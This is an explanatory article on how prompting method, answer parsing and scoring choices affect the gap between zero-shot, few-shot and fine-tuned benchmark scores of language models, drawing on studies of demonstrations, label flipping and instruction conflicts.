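# The gap between zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned performance in language models

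## Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned scores, and the gap between them

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Researchers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. These scores depend on how the tester presents the questions. A model may do badly with only an instruction, better with a few worked examples in the prompt (the text it receives), and better still after training on the task. The gaps between these scores matter because people use benchmark results to judge what a model can do.

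A base model is trained only to predict the next token. Given a question, it continues the text, and the most likely continuation is not always an answer. In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) gave written instructions to GPT-2, an early base model from OpenAI. It was right 2% of the time on tasks such as returning the fourth word of a sentence. When they asked it to write questions about the highlights of a news story, about a quarter of the outputs they sampled continued the list of highlights instead.

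To get an instruction-tuned model, developers train a base model further on instructions paired with good responses, and often then on human or automatic feedback. In an early case, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, rewrote more than 60 existing datasets as instructions and trained a 137-billion-parameter base model on them. (Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts.)

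Now take an invented case. A firm sorts customer messages under a dozen codes of its own, such as B2 for a billing dispute and D1 for a late delivery. A tester can put this job to a model in three ways:

- Zero-shot: the prompt holds an instruction, a list of the codes and the message to sort.
- Few-shot: the prompt also holds some demonstrations, say five old messages, each with the code that a clerk gave it. The model's weights do not change.
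- After supervised fine-tuning: the firm first trains the model on several thousand old messages with their codes, which does change the weights, and then tests it on new messages.

### The GPT-3 comparison

Researchers have reported these settings side by side since *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the base model GPT-3. At the time, getting a good score on a new task usually meant fine-tuning on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues wanted to know how well a big enough model could do without fine-tuning. They tested GPT-3 with an instruction only, with one demonstration, and with as many demonstrations as its prompt could hold, typically 10 to 100.

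| Benchmark (% correct) | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 one-shot | GPT-3 few-shot | T5-11B fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 50.1 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 37.4 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 34.5 |
| LAMBADA | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | – |

The first three benchmarks consist of factual questions that the model had to answer from memory. The last column gives scores for a different, smaller model, Google's T5, because Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3. So the table shows GPT-3's gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores, but not between few-shot and fine-tuned scores, though people have often read it as showing both.

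Demonstrations nearly tripled GPT-3's score on WebQuestions and raised its score on TriviaQA by 7 points. The model is unlikely to have learned that many facts from a few dozen unrelated questions. Brown and colleagues suspected that the WebQuestions questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike the model's training data. The effect of format is clearer on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. A model that only continues text has no indication that the sentence must end with the next word, so it also assigns probability to longer continuations. Several demonstrations in a fill-in-the-blank layout fixed this, but a single one lowered the score, apparently because the model needed several to pick up the pattern. The smallest model in the family lost almost 20 points even with several. On most tasks Brown and colleagues tried, the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores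 tended to grow with model size.

### Defining the gap

Write $S(m, t, e)$ for the score of model $m$ on task $t$ under elicitation $e$. Elicitation here covers everything the tester does to get the best answer out: the wording, the demonstrations, any fine-tuning, and the method of reading the answer. Let $e_0$ be the default test and $B$ the set of elicitations that a stated budget of effort allows, with $e_0$ among them. The elicitation gap is then

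$$G_B(m,t) = \max_{e \in B} S(m,t,e) - S(m,t,e_0).$$

The gap can never be negative, and a bigger budget can only widen it or leave it unchanged. A tester who tries a hundred prompts will usually report a larger gap than one who tries three on the same model and task, so a gap reported without its budget is almost meaningless. Even with the budget stated, the gap is only a lower bound, because someone with more time or a better idea might get a higher score from the model.

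The resources behind a score include the number of demonstrations or training examples, the number of prompts tried, the computing power used for training, and the labelled data used to choose among the options. Testers most easily forget the labelled data. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that much supposedly few-shot work had used large held-out sets of labelled examples to choose its prompts. They called this tuned few-shot learning, as distinct from true few-shot learning, in which the tester has only the handful of examples.

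One study tested how well prompts can be chosen with only five labelled examples. It covered nine models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families and 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace, with about a dozen candidate prompts for each kind. Prompts were chosen by cross-validation, which checks how well the model predicts each example from the other four, and by a related method based on data compression. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones, which were identified with held-out labels. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, against 9% for a random pick. In the smaller models, using up to 40 examples didn't clearly help.

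Perez and colleagues recommended counting every labelled example that influenced any choice. By that rule, a five-shot score uses 1,005 examples if someone selected the prompt using 1,000 labelled questions, and the fair comparison is with a model fine-tuned on 1,005 examples. The objection partly applies to GPT-3's few-shot scores, since Brown and colleagues chose the number of demonstrations using development data wherever they had some. The models in this experiment are old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording, but the same counting rule applies to them.

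A recent competition shows how much a score can rise when teams have many attempts. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) invited teams to run small models on unseen puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad. The organizers' own simple entry used the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 and scored 9.4 out of 100. The winning team scored 19.8 with the same model, which Sánchez and colleagues attribute to better decoding (how the program picks each token) and better handling of the output. But teams could submit up to ten times a day for a month and saw their score on part of the tasks after each successful run, and reports of the 10-point gain should mention this.

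### Three parts of the gap

Suppose the invented firm's model sorts 62% of the test messages correctly zero-shot, 78% with five demonstrations and 90% after fine-tuning. If the budget allowed all of this, the gap is 90 − 62 = 28 points.

Then somebody reads the zero-shot outputs. The scoring program accepts only a bare code, and the model has often written a full sentence with the right code inside it. A more lenient answer parser, the piece of software that finds the answer in the text, lifts the zero-shot score from 62 to 74. So 12 of the 28 points were a matter of answer form: the model had the right answer and wrote it where the program did not look. (Assume that the other two scores stay where they are, because demonstrations and training had already led the model to write bare codes.)

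The remaining 16 points reflect both task identification, which is working out what the firm wants, and the ability to do it. Demonstrations recover 4 of them and only training recovers the other 12, but we can't assume that the 4 measure identification and the 12 measure ability, because the codes are a convention. If the clerks file a late refund under billing and not under delivery, a model can't work that out from the message, however well it reads. Thousands of training examples may simply be a slow way of telling the model which task it has. Separating the two requires other evidence, such as an estimate in bits of how much generalizable information the model takes in from its training examples.

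*Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?* (2026) covers a real task of this kind, applying a clinical coding scheme to the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. With demonstrations, the F1 score of the small open model Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.620 to 0.817, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.385 to 0.782. F1 combines missed items and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. One fixed set of demonstrations worked as well as a set picked afresh for each stretch of speech. That would fit with the demonstrations mainly conveying the coding rules, though the scores alone cannot rule out that much of the gain came from showing the models what form the answer should take.

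Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) attempted a split of this sort in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, using four instruction-tuned models and nine classification datasets. They sorted the zero-shot outputs into three groups: answers outside the permitted labels, permitted answers worded in a way the scoring script missed, and answers the script could parse. Then they added five random demonstrations. Most of the gain came from outputs moving from the first two groups into the third. Among answers that were already parseable, the demonstrations corrected many errors but introduced a similar number.

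The part of the gap that comes from answer format is the easiest to measure, since it only requires parsing stored outputs a second time. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) did this for models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. Such models often score higher on general multiple-choice tests too, which looks like a broad gain in ability. On 500 school science questions, the gain over the base model was 30.6 points with a parser that reads only answers inside a typeset box, as is customary in mathematics, but 9.8 points on the same outputs with a parser that also reads answers stated in the running text. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three benchmarks, format accounted for 82% of the reported gain. It accounted for almost none of the gain in one 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training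 recipe. Because the share varies between models, testers have to measure it each time.

### Two ways of scoring an answer

Much of this trouble starts with the choice between two scoring methods. The tester can let the model write and then read the answer from the text, as in the cases above, or compare the probabilities the model gives to each option.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing base models, describes two versions of probability scoring. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt lists the options under letters, and the tester compares the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on. In the cloze version, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester compares the probabilities of the answers themselves as continuations. The choice of version can matter more than demonstrations do. Published scores for the base model Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge,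 a set of school science questions, include 60.2 with the cloze version and 78.6 with the multiple-choice version, both with 25 demonstrations.

The cloze version has a further snag. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers lose to short ones. Testers correct for this by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens or characters, or by comparing it with the probability of the same answer $a$ when a neutral prompt $u$ replaces the question $q$:

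$$\ln \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid u)}.$$

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, argued for a version of this last rule. Their example is a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", but the model puts much of its probability on "bathtub", an equally good answer that isn't among the options. The rarer phrase "whirlpool bath" can then score lower than "puddle". On the science benchmark OpenBookQA, the largest GPT-3 scored 58.0 zero-shot with their rule and 33.2 with raw probability. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the best ending for a passage, the same model scored 53.5 with their rule and 77.2 with plain division by length.

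*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) later limited this explanation by showing that competition from unlisted wordings cannot change the model's choice if those wordings together have less probability than the margin between the top two options. Wei and colleagues dealt with the problem more simply by listing the permitted answers in the prompt.

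The choice of scoring method can also create a gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) scored 22 models with both letters and cloze scoring. The zero-shot average on ARC-Challenge was 77.8 with letters and 41.5 with cloze, while on HellaSwag it was 34.4 with letters and 70.8 with cloze. Demonstrations helped far more when the method suited the benchmark poorly, though even ten of them often failed to bring its score up to that of the better method. A tester who uses letters on HellaSwag will therefore see a large few-shot gain that mostly makes up for a poor choice of method. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) took the sensible precaution of scoring each model with both methods and reporting the better result, which is a small, declared elicitation effort.

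Reading answers from generated text avoids these puzzles but again depends on a parser to find the answer. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 instruction-tuned models zero-shot and asked each to finish with its answer in a set phrase. Strict parsing lowered Llama-3 70B's mathematics score by about 30 points, nearly all of it because the program could not find the answer. Strict scoring misjudged about 6% of answers on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 27% on the harder MATH. On questions about a given passage, Gemma-3 27B almost always used the required phrase but still lost 29 points, often because its answers were wordier than the reference.

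Probability scoring can also hide a gap, because it forces a choice even from a model that would have rambled or refused. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the option to which instruction-tuned models gave the highest first-token probability with the answer they then wrote, and found that the first was a poor guide to the second. Only the written answer matters for the invented firm, because its software needs a bare code.

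A model's probabilities can be a better measure of what it knows than its answers to direct questions. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared the two methods on grammar in 101 languages and found that the models showed more grammatical knowledge in their probabilities. This was also true of base models, so instruction tuning cannot be the whole cause. The difference was largest in languages with plenty of training text.

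## What examples in the prompt contribute

Examples in the prompt can raise a model's score in two ways. They can help it identify the task by showing typical inputs and the form of the answer, or they can teach it a new rule, such as a hypothetical firm's practice of filing late refunds under billing. Researchers call both in-context learning, although only the second is learning in the ordinary sense.

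If demonstrations only identify the task, a few-shot gain reflects an ability the model already had, and a clearer instruction might have worked just as well. But if the demonstrations teach a rule, rewording the instruction would have helped only if the new wording stated that rule.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether models learn a task from the pairing of inputs and labels in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They kept the inputs of 16 demonstrations but gave each one a label picked at random from the permitted set. If a model learns the task from the pairs, random labels should ruin its score, much as training on them ruins an ordinary classifier.

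The six models tested ranged from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large to the 175-billion-parameter base version of GPT-3. The 26 datasets comprised 16 classification tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same, and 10 multiple-choice tasks, though the two largest models ran on only six of the datasets. Each model was scored by two methods, hence the paper's count of "12 models". The direct method compares the probability of each label given the input, and the channel method compares the probability of the input given each label.

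Correct demonstrations usually beat no demonstrations. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowers performance by only 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, three of the four combinations of model and task type they tried kept 92% to 100% of the gain from demonstrations. The exception was the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on classification, where performance fell by nearly 10%.

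When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs in the demonstrations with random sentences from unrelated text, scores mostly fell by 3 to 16 points. When they replaced the labels with random English words, scores fell by 5 to 16 points under the direct method, but by no more than 2 under the channel method, which doesn't require the model to produce a label. The kind of text and the set of labels therefore mattered more than how inputs and labels were paired. Scores also levelled off after about eight demonstrations, which makes sense if demonstrations mostly convey the format and the labels, since a few examples are enough for that.

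This result, one of the best known about prompting, supports a narrower claim than "labels don't matter", which is how people often describe it. On many of the classification datasets, several of the smaller models were no better than random guessing under the direct method even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much. The tasks were also of familiar kinds with meaningful label words, and a model trained on a great deal of text can connect praise with "positive" without any help from the prompt. Random labels also don't point to a different rule, because in a task with two labels about half of them are right by chance and the rest contradict those.

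*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a reply published within months, used two new measures of how strongly performance depends on correct labels. It found that this dependence varied a good deal, mainly with the wordiness of the prompt template and the size of the model. An average over many datasets and models can hide that variation.

### Flipped labels

A harder test is to swap the labels consistently, so that every favourable review in the prompt is labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". The answer key for the test questions does not change. A model that ignores the demonstrations keeps its score, while one that follows them falls below 50%, the score expected from guessing.

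*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports results of this test for several families of models. Small models lost only a little accuracy, while large ones dropped well below 50%, which means they had adopted the swapped labels despite what their training suggested about those words. The GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing. In another experiment, the labels were words unrelated to the task, and the small models lost more accuracy than the large ones because the label words no longer helped them.

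Large models can therefore infer a new rule from demonstrations, at least a simple one. The model still has to classify each review as favourable or unfavourable, which it could already do. The demonstrations add only that the answer should be reversed, which is one bit of information when there are two labels.

Small models still struggled with flipped labels in 2025. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks with up to eight demonstrations. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, correct demonstrations raised the average score from 69.5% to 79.3%, and demonstrations with flipped labels lowered it to 52.8%. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, the model scored 90.4% zero-shot, 92.5% with correct demonstrations and 47.4% with flipped ones.

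Krishna Kumar concludes that prompting at this scale can refine the meanings a model has already given to labels but cannot override them. The main evidence is an "override rate" of exactly zero, which counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model. The scores are more informative, because they show that eight examples with consistently flipped labels lowered accuracy by 43 points, to near 50%, on a task the model could do almost perfectly without examples. The model did not learn the flipped rule, but the examples clearly affected it. The drop is far larger than the one from random labels in the 2022 experiment, and consistent evidence for a wrong rule may do more damage than evidence that cancels out.

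Results on one dataset in the same study, QQP, were quite different. The model has to decide whether two questions are duplicates, and it scored 40.6% zero-shot, 78.4% with correct demonstrations and 71.6% when every label in the demonstrations was flipped, which is still 31 points above zero-shot. A likely reason is that the model strongly favoured one label without demonstrations, and seeing both labels in use corrected this. The scores exclude answers that the script could not match to a label, so the gain can't simply come from more readable answers.

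### Worked solutions in mathematics

A model can learn little from a demonstration whose answer is a one-word label. In mathematics, a demonstration can include a chain of thought, from which a model could in principle learn a way of reasoning. In the early 2020s, adding such worked solutions to the prompt was a standard way to raise scores.

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether chain-of-thought demonstrations still helped newer models. They used instruction-tuned models, mostly from 2024: Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Llama 3 from 1 to 70 billion, two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, and Mistral's Ministral-8B. They tested the models on the full test sets of GSM8K (1,319 problems) and MATH (5,000 problems). Every prompt, with or without demonstrations, told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a typeset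 box.

Cheng and colleagues first found that eight worked solutions beat none on GSM8K, as in older work, but the scoring script caused the difference. Two widely used evaluation packages take the last number in the output as the answer. The demonstrations end with a sentence like "So the answer is 6", and a model that copies this ending puts its answer last. Without demonstrations, the model puts its answer in a box, as instructed, and the script sometimes takes a different number. When Cheng and colleagues made the script read the box, the zero-shot score of Qwen2.5-72B rose from 91.58% to 95.83%, compared with 95.75% with eight demonstrations. On MATH, the same model scored 81.64% zero-shot and 81.30% with eight demonstrations.

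The few-shot figure for GSM8K may still come from the old script, so the tie there may not be exact. A further round of tests used the corrected script in every setting and tried seven ways of choosing the eight demonstrations, including random choice and similarity to the test question. For most models, the few-shot scores were about the same as the zero-shot score or lower. Demonstrations with solutions written by stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, worked better than the traditional ones but rarely beat using no demonstrations.

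Several tests with damaged demonstrations support the same conclusion. Under the old script, blanking out the question in each demonstration lowered the score somewhat. Blanking out the reasoning as well lowered it further, and also removing the closing phrase brought it down to the zero-shot level, so the demonstrations had helped with the form of the answer. Under the corrected script, Cheng and colleagues replaced half the words with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word. The score barely changed in most settings, especially for the 72-billion-parameter model.

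Demonstrations can change many of a model's answers with little effect on its accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B made almost the same number of mistakes on GSM8K with eight demonstrations as with none, but only 91 mistakes occurred in both conditions, while 92 occurred only zero-shot and 91 only with demonstrations. These counts cast doubt on the inference, drawn by the researchers who reported them, that strong models largely ignore the demonstrations. It seems safer to conclude that the demonstrations contained no useful information about how to solve these problems that the models lacked.

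Weaker and older models were an exception. Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and the original Qwen-7B all gained clearly from worked solutions even under the corrected script, so for them the benefit went beyond the form of the answer. Cheng and colleagues explain this by saying that strong models have absorbed such reasoning in training. But they define a strong model as one that does better zero-shot than few-shot, which makes the claim that strong models don't need demonstrations true by definition. What the data do show is that the benefit had disappeared in most of the instruction-tuned models of 2024, including some with only 1.5 or 3 billion parameters. (The base version of Qwen2.5-72B still gained about 5 points on MATH.)

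The paper also reports large losses on other benchmarks when demonstrations were added. On a set of law-school reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 71.75% to 3.72%. In these runs, the prompt made the models produce repetitive or illogical text, so the scores are a poor measure of what models can learn from examples.

### Correct demonstrations that do harm

Demonstrations can also lower a score when all of them are correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited the inputs of some demonstrations and made sure the answers stayed correct. For SST-2, they used edits that reverse the meaning. For example, a sentence saying that the writer can call a film wonderful, labelled "positive", becomes one saying that the writer can't, labelled "negative". The percentages in the table below are the share of the 32 demonstrations that they edited in this way.

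| Accuracy (%) on SST-2 | Zero-shot | 0% edited | 50% edited | 100% edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 66.0 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 |

Editing half the demonstrations lowers scores only slightly. Editing all of them drops the two Llama models far below their zero-shot scores, but the largest model's score in the table hardly changes. Confusion about the task can't explain much of this, because every demonstration came with an instruction to do sentiment analysis. Qiu and colleagues also replaced the inputs with neutral facts, such as that the sun rises in the east. Llama-3.1-8B still scored 95.1% with all 32 replaced, so irrelevant examples harmed it much less than relevant but edited ones.

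Their explanation is that a model takes more from demonstrations than the relation between input and label. It also picks up what sort of input to expect and which features matter. If every example contains a negation that reverses the meaning, a model may treat the reversal as part of the task and apply it to plain sentences. To separate being correct from being useful, they define the usefulness of demonstration $i$ in a set $D$ as

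$$U_i = R(D \setminus i) - R(D),$$

where $R(D)$ is the error rate on the test questions with the whole set in the prompt and $R(D \setminus i)$ is the error rate without that one demonstration. A useful demonstration has a positive $U_i$. Whether its answer is correct does not settle the sign, which also depends on the other demonstrations and on the test questions.

If this is right, the edited demonstrations should help when the test sentences contain the same kind of negation, and the ordinary ones should hurt. This happened for most models. On negated test sentences, Llama-2-7B scored 93.6% zero-shot, 48.0% with ordinary demonstrations and 88.7% with edited ones. The larger Qwen2.5-32B scored 79.1%, 37.3% and 99.2% in the same three conditions. The ordinary demonstrations were correct, but they more than halved the 32-billion-parameter model's score because the test sentences were of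 a different kind. The explanation does not account for the two smallest of the newer models, Gemma-4-2B and Qwen3.5-2B, which got worse on negated sentences as the share of negated demonstrations rose.

In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to the demonstrations and shuffled the premises, without changing the demonstrations' answers. They used ProverQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given some facts. On the hard puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.0% zero-shot, 57.8% with eight clean demonstrations and 51.9% with eight edited ones, so the edits eliminated the gain. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 74.5% to 67.6%, still well above its zero-shot score of 56.5%. Most of the newest and largest models lost less than 2 points.

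The clean demonstrations in this experiment raised Qwen2.5-72B from 59.3% to 75.2%, although the same model gained nothing from worked solutions on GSM8K and MATH. One possible reason is that the puzzles depend on a convention about when to answer "uncertain" instead of "false", which worked examples make clear. Some newer models gained less or nothing, with Qwen3.5-27B rising from 82.0% to 87.1% and Gemma-4-31B falling from 87.3% to 85.9%. A result from school mathematics therefore may not carry over to another kind of reasoning, or to the next generation of models.

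### Order and calibration

Early work on few-shot prompting found that reordering the same demonstrations could change a score substantially. This was partly because models were biased towards the label that appeared most often in the prompt, the label that appeared last, and words that are common in general. Zhao and colleagues described these biases in 2021, and Krishna Kumar also lists them. The usual remedy was calibration, in which the tester estimates how far the model leans towards each label regardless of the input and corrects the probabilities accordingly.

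Position effects persist in some later models, but they follow no simple rule. Qiu and colleagues edited 28 of 32 demonstrations and varied where the edited ones appeared in the prompt. Llama-2-7B did worst when they came last, nearest the question (58.1%, against 72.9% for random positions), while Llama-3.1-8B did worst when they came first. Llama-3.1-70B stayed at about 100% regardless of their position.

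### Hundreds of demonstrations

GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once, which limited testers to a few dozen short examples. By 2024, models such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 could read up to 128,000 tokens, according to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), and researchers began to put hundreds or thousands of examples into one prompt. They often pick these examples at random and reuse the same set for every question.

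Agarwal and colleagues made the first systematic study of many-shot prompting in 2024. According to the summary in *AdapShot* (2026), they found substantial gains from hundreds of demonstrations and also tried two variants that need fewer human-written answers. Bertsch and colleagues later found that as the number of examples grew, scores kept rising, particularly on tasks with many possible labels, and the order of the examples mattered less. These continued gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that demonstrations only identify the task, because a model should not need a five-hundredth example to identify the answer format. When there are many labels, however, each new example may show a label that earlier examples did not include, or clarify the difference between two similar labels.

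Not every task benefits equally from more examples. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) describes a model specially trained to use many examples in the prompt to predict a category from a row of tabular data. Going from 8 to 512 examples improved this model's accuracy by over 15%. Over the same range, GPT-5-mini improved by about 4.7% and OpenAI's o3-mini by only about 1.8%, with o3-mini's accuracy falling between 64 and 512 examples. The specially trained model's improvement shows that the added examples contained useful information, but the general-purpose models used little of it.

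*AdapShot* reports a distinction from work by Gu and colleagues in 2025 that may help here. In some tasks, the model only has to find the few demonstrations that resemble the question and answer the same way. In others, it has to combine evidence from all of them. Models handled 64,000 tokens of demonstrations on look-up tasks, but some were already getting worse at 16,000 on combining tasks. Sorting messages under many codes is closer to looking things up, while estimating a statistical relation from 500 rows of numbers is closer to combining evidence.

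The effect of examples is less settled for reasoning tasks. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) accepts that order matters less in ordinary classification once there are enough demonstrations, but questions whether this holds for long series of worked solutions. It treats such a series as something like a curriculum, in which order matters, and argues that choosing examples similar to the question, a common method in classification, fails for reasoning. The counting rule of Perez and colleagues matters here too, because a many-shot prompt can use as many labelled examples as a small fine-tuning set.

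### Rules that no model could guess

In most of the experiments so far, the model could have done much of the task without demonstrations. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) used two tasks designed to prevent this. In one, the model has to work out from solved examples which arithmetic operation a problem calls for. In the other, invented words stand for real ones, so that "blimontar glemorax" means "red hat". Four small models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families could only guess without demonstrations but did well with them. For tasks like these, the whole few-shot gain depends on the content of the input-output pairs.

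As expected, wrong labels matter much more here. Jiao and colleagues corrupted one demonstration and left the others correct. Accuracy fell by 16 points on average and by as much as 58 in the worst case, and it still fell when the prompt contained seven correct examples and one wrong one. In the 2022 experiment, random labels on all 16 demonstrations lowered performance by at most about 5 points. This difference is expected if a model relies on the input-label pairs only when it has no other information to use, but the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

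When the corrupted example turned a right answer into a wrong one in the arithmetic task, Qwen3-4B had used the operation from that example 81% of the time. Jiao and colleagues then examined the models with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a piece of information in a model's internal activity. The early and middle layers contained traces of both the correct and the corrupted rule, and a clear preference for an answer formed only in the late layers. Switching off a small number of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, improved accuracy by more than 10%.

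A model can apply a rule from demonstrations without being able to state it. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models nine sets of tasks whose rule appears only in the examples, such as transforming a grid of symbols or translating into an artificial language. Asking for a chain of thought before the answer lowered accuracy by an average of 5.1 points compared with asking for the answer directly. The difference grew with more demonstrations on the two benchmarks where the researchers varied their number. On one artificial language, the models got 16.7% of the answers right with a chain of thought, but they both stated the right rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3% of cases.

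Step-by-step reasoning lowered scores partly because it put distance between the demonstrations and the answer. When Zheng and colleagues had the models recite Shakespeare's sonnets in that gap, scores generally fell as the recitation got longer. When they moved the model's written reasoning in front of the demonstrations, scores recovered much of the loss. The models dated from before mid-2025, and newer ones may be better at stating the rules they infer. Testing the older models only with step-by-step reasoning would have underestimated how much they learned from the demonstrations.

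Outside the laboratory, this kind of information is mostly conventions, such as the firm's codes, the meaning of an in-house abbreviation, or the point at which a team of annotators starts to call a comment abusive. If the people who follow a convention can state it, an instruction can often convey it as well as examples can. But clerks who have sorted messages for years may not be able to state the rule they follow. The firm's old messages are then the only record of it, and five of them can't cover a dozen codes, let alone the late refunds.

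## When examples and instructions disagree

In most of the experiments so far, nothing in the prompt contradicted the demonstrations, but real prompts sometimes contain such contradictions. For example, the invented firm's manual may put late refunds under delivery, while its clerks have filed them under billing for years. If a prompt includes both the manual's rule and five of the old messages with the clerks' labels, the rule and the examples lead to different answers.

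People who say that demonstrations outweigh instructions may mean any of three things:

- Demonstrations add more to accuracy than an instruction does, when the two agree.
- The model does what the demonstrations show, when the two conflict.
- The model can do without an instruction if it has demonstrations, but can't do without the demonstrations.

Even if the examples make the task so obvious that a model may not need an instruction, the model may still follow an instruction that contradicts them.

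### Damaged and misleading instructions

Most of the older evidence concerns which parts of a prompt a model can do without. In *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned two sizes of T5 on more than 1,400 tasks, each with a written definition, and tested them on new tasks. Some prompts contained only the definition, and others added two solved examples. Gu and colleagues then damaged the definitions, for instance by shuffling the words or substituting another task's definition. The table gives simple averages for the 3-billion-parameter model over the six categories of English tasks in which the answer had to match exactly.

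| Definition in the prompt | Score without examples (%) | Score with two examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 53 |
| Correct, with its words shuffled | 12 | 49 |
| Taken from another task | near 0 | 40 |

Shuffling the definition's words lowered scores by 28 points without examples and by less than 4 with two examples, so the examples could largely replace a readable definition. They could not fully make up for a wrong definition, which still lowered scores by about 12 points.

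A random instruction with correct examples beat the correct instruction alone in three of these six categories and lost in the other three, with the same average, although Gu and colleagues conclude that it mostly wins. For this model, a correct definition and two examples helped about equally. In the bottom row, the definition also conflicts with the examples, since each describes a different task. The model must often have followed the examples, because the wrong definition by itself left it near zero. The 11-billion-parameter model lost slightly more from the same swap, falling from 59% to 44%. On grammar correction it lost almost nothing, presumably because two corrected sentences make that task clear.

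Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested how models respond to instructions that are readable but wrong. They wrote more than 30 templates for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some asked the right question. Others asked something else, such as whether the text was sports news, or inserted an unrelated sentence about soup stock. In most of these tests, the models were trained on the examples. Only GPT-3 was given its examples, 16 of them, in the prompt. It scored about the same with right, misleading and irrelevant templates, and did much worse only when the template added no text to the two sentences.

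That last result makes it hard to argue that the models ignored the template. But the required answer words mattered far more than the question. After training on 32 examples, the small model ALBERT had a median accuracy 22 points lower if "yes" and "no" had swapped meanings. With another model, a misleading question answered by "yes" or "no" often led to higher accuracy than a proper question answered by "cat" or "dog".

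Without examples, most of these models scored close to chance, so their results are little evidence of whether they understood the question. The exception was T0, an early family of instruction-tuned models. Its most broadly trained version, T0++, scored 78% when the template asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a proper question. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would have scored 52.7%. The prompt contained no demonstrations that conflicted with the instruction, so T0++ apparently relied on its training to infer the usual task from the pair of sentences, and did that instead.

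Large recent models are much better at following an instruction that goes against the usual task, as Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) found in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*. They told Qwen3.5 models to pick a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment or double the answer to a sum, again without demonstrations. They counted only questions that a model got right under the normal instruction. When told to pick a wrong option on a school reading test, the 0.8-billion-parameter model still gave the right answer to 96% of these questions, and the 27-billion-parameter model to 4%. But on one set of arithmetic problems, the largest model ignored the request to double the answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter one.

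Cheng and colleagues found that most instruction-tuned models of 2024 didn't need demonstrations in mathematics. That is the reverse of what happened with T5. But the demonstrated solutions agreed with the instruction, so the result can't show which one a model would follow if they conflicted.

### Fifty turns against one instruction

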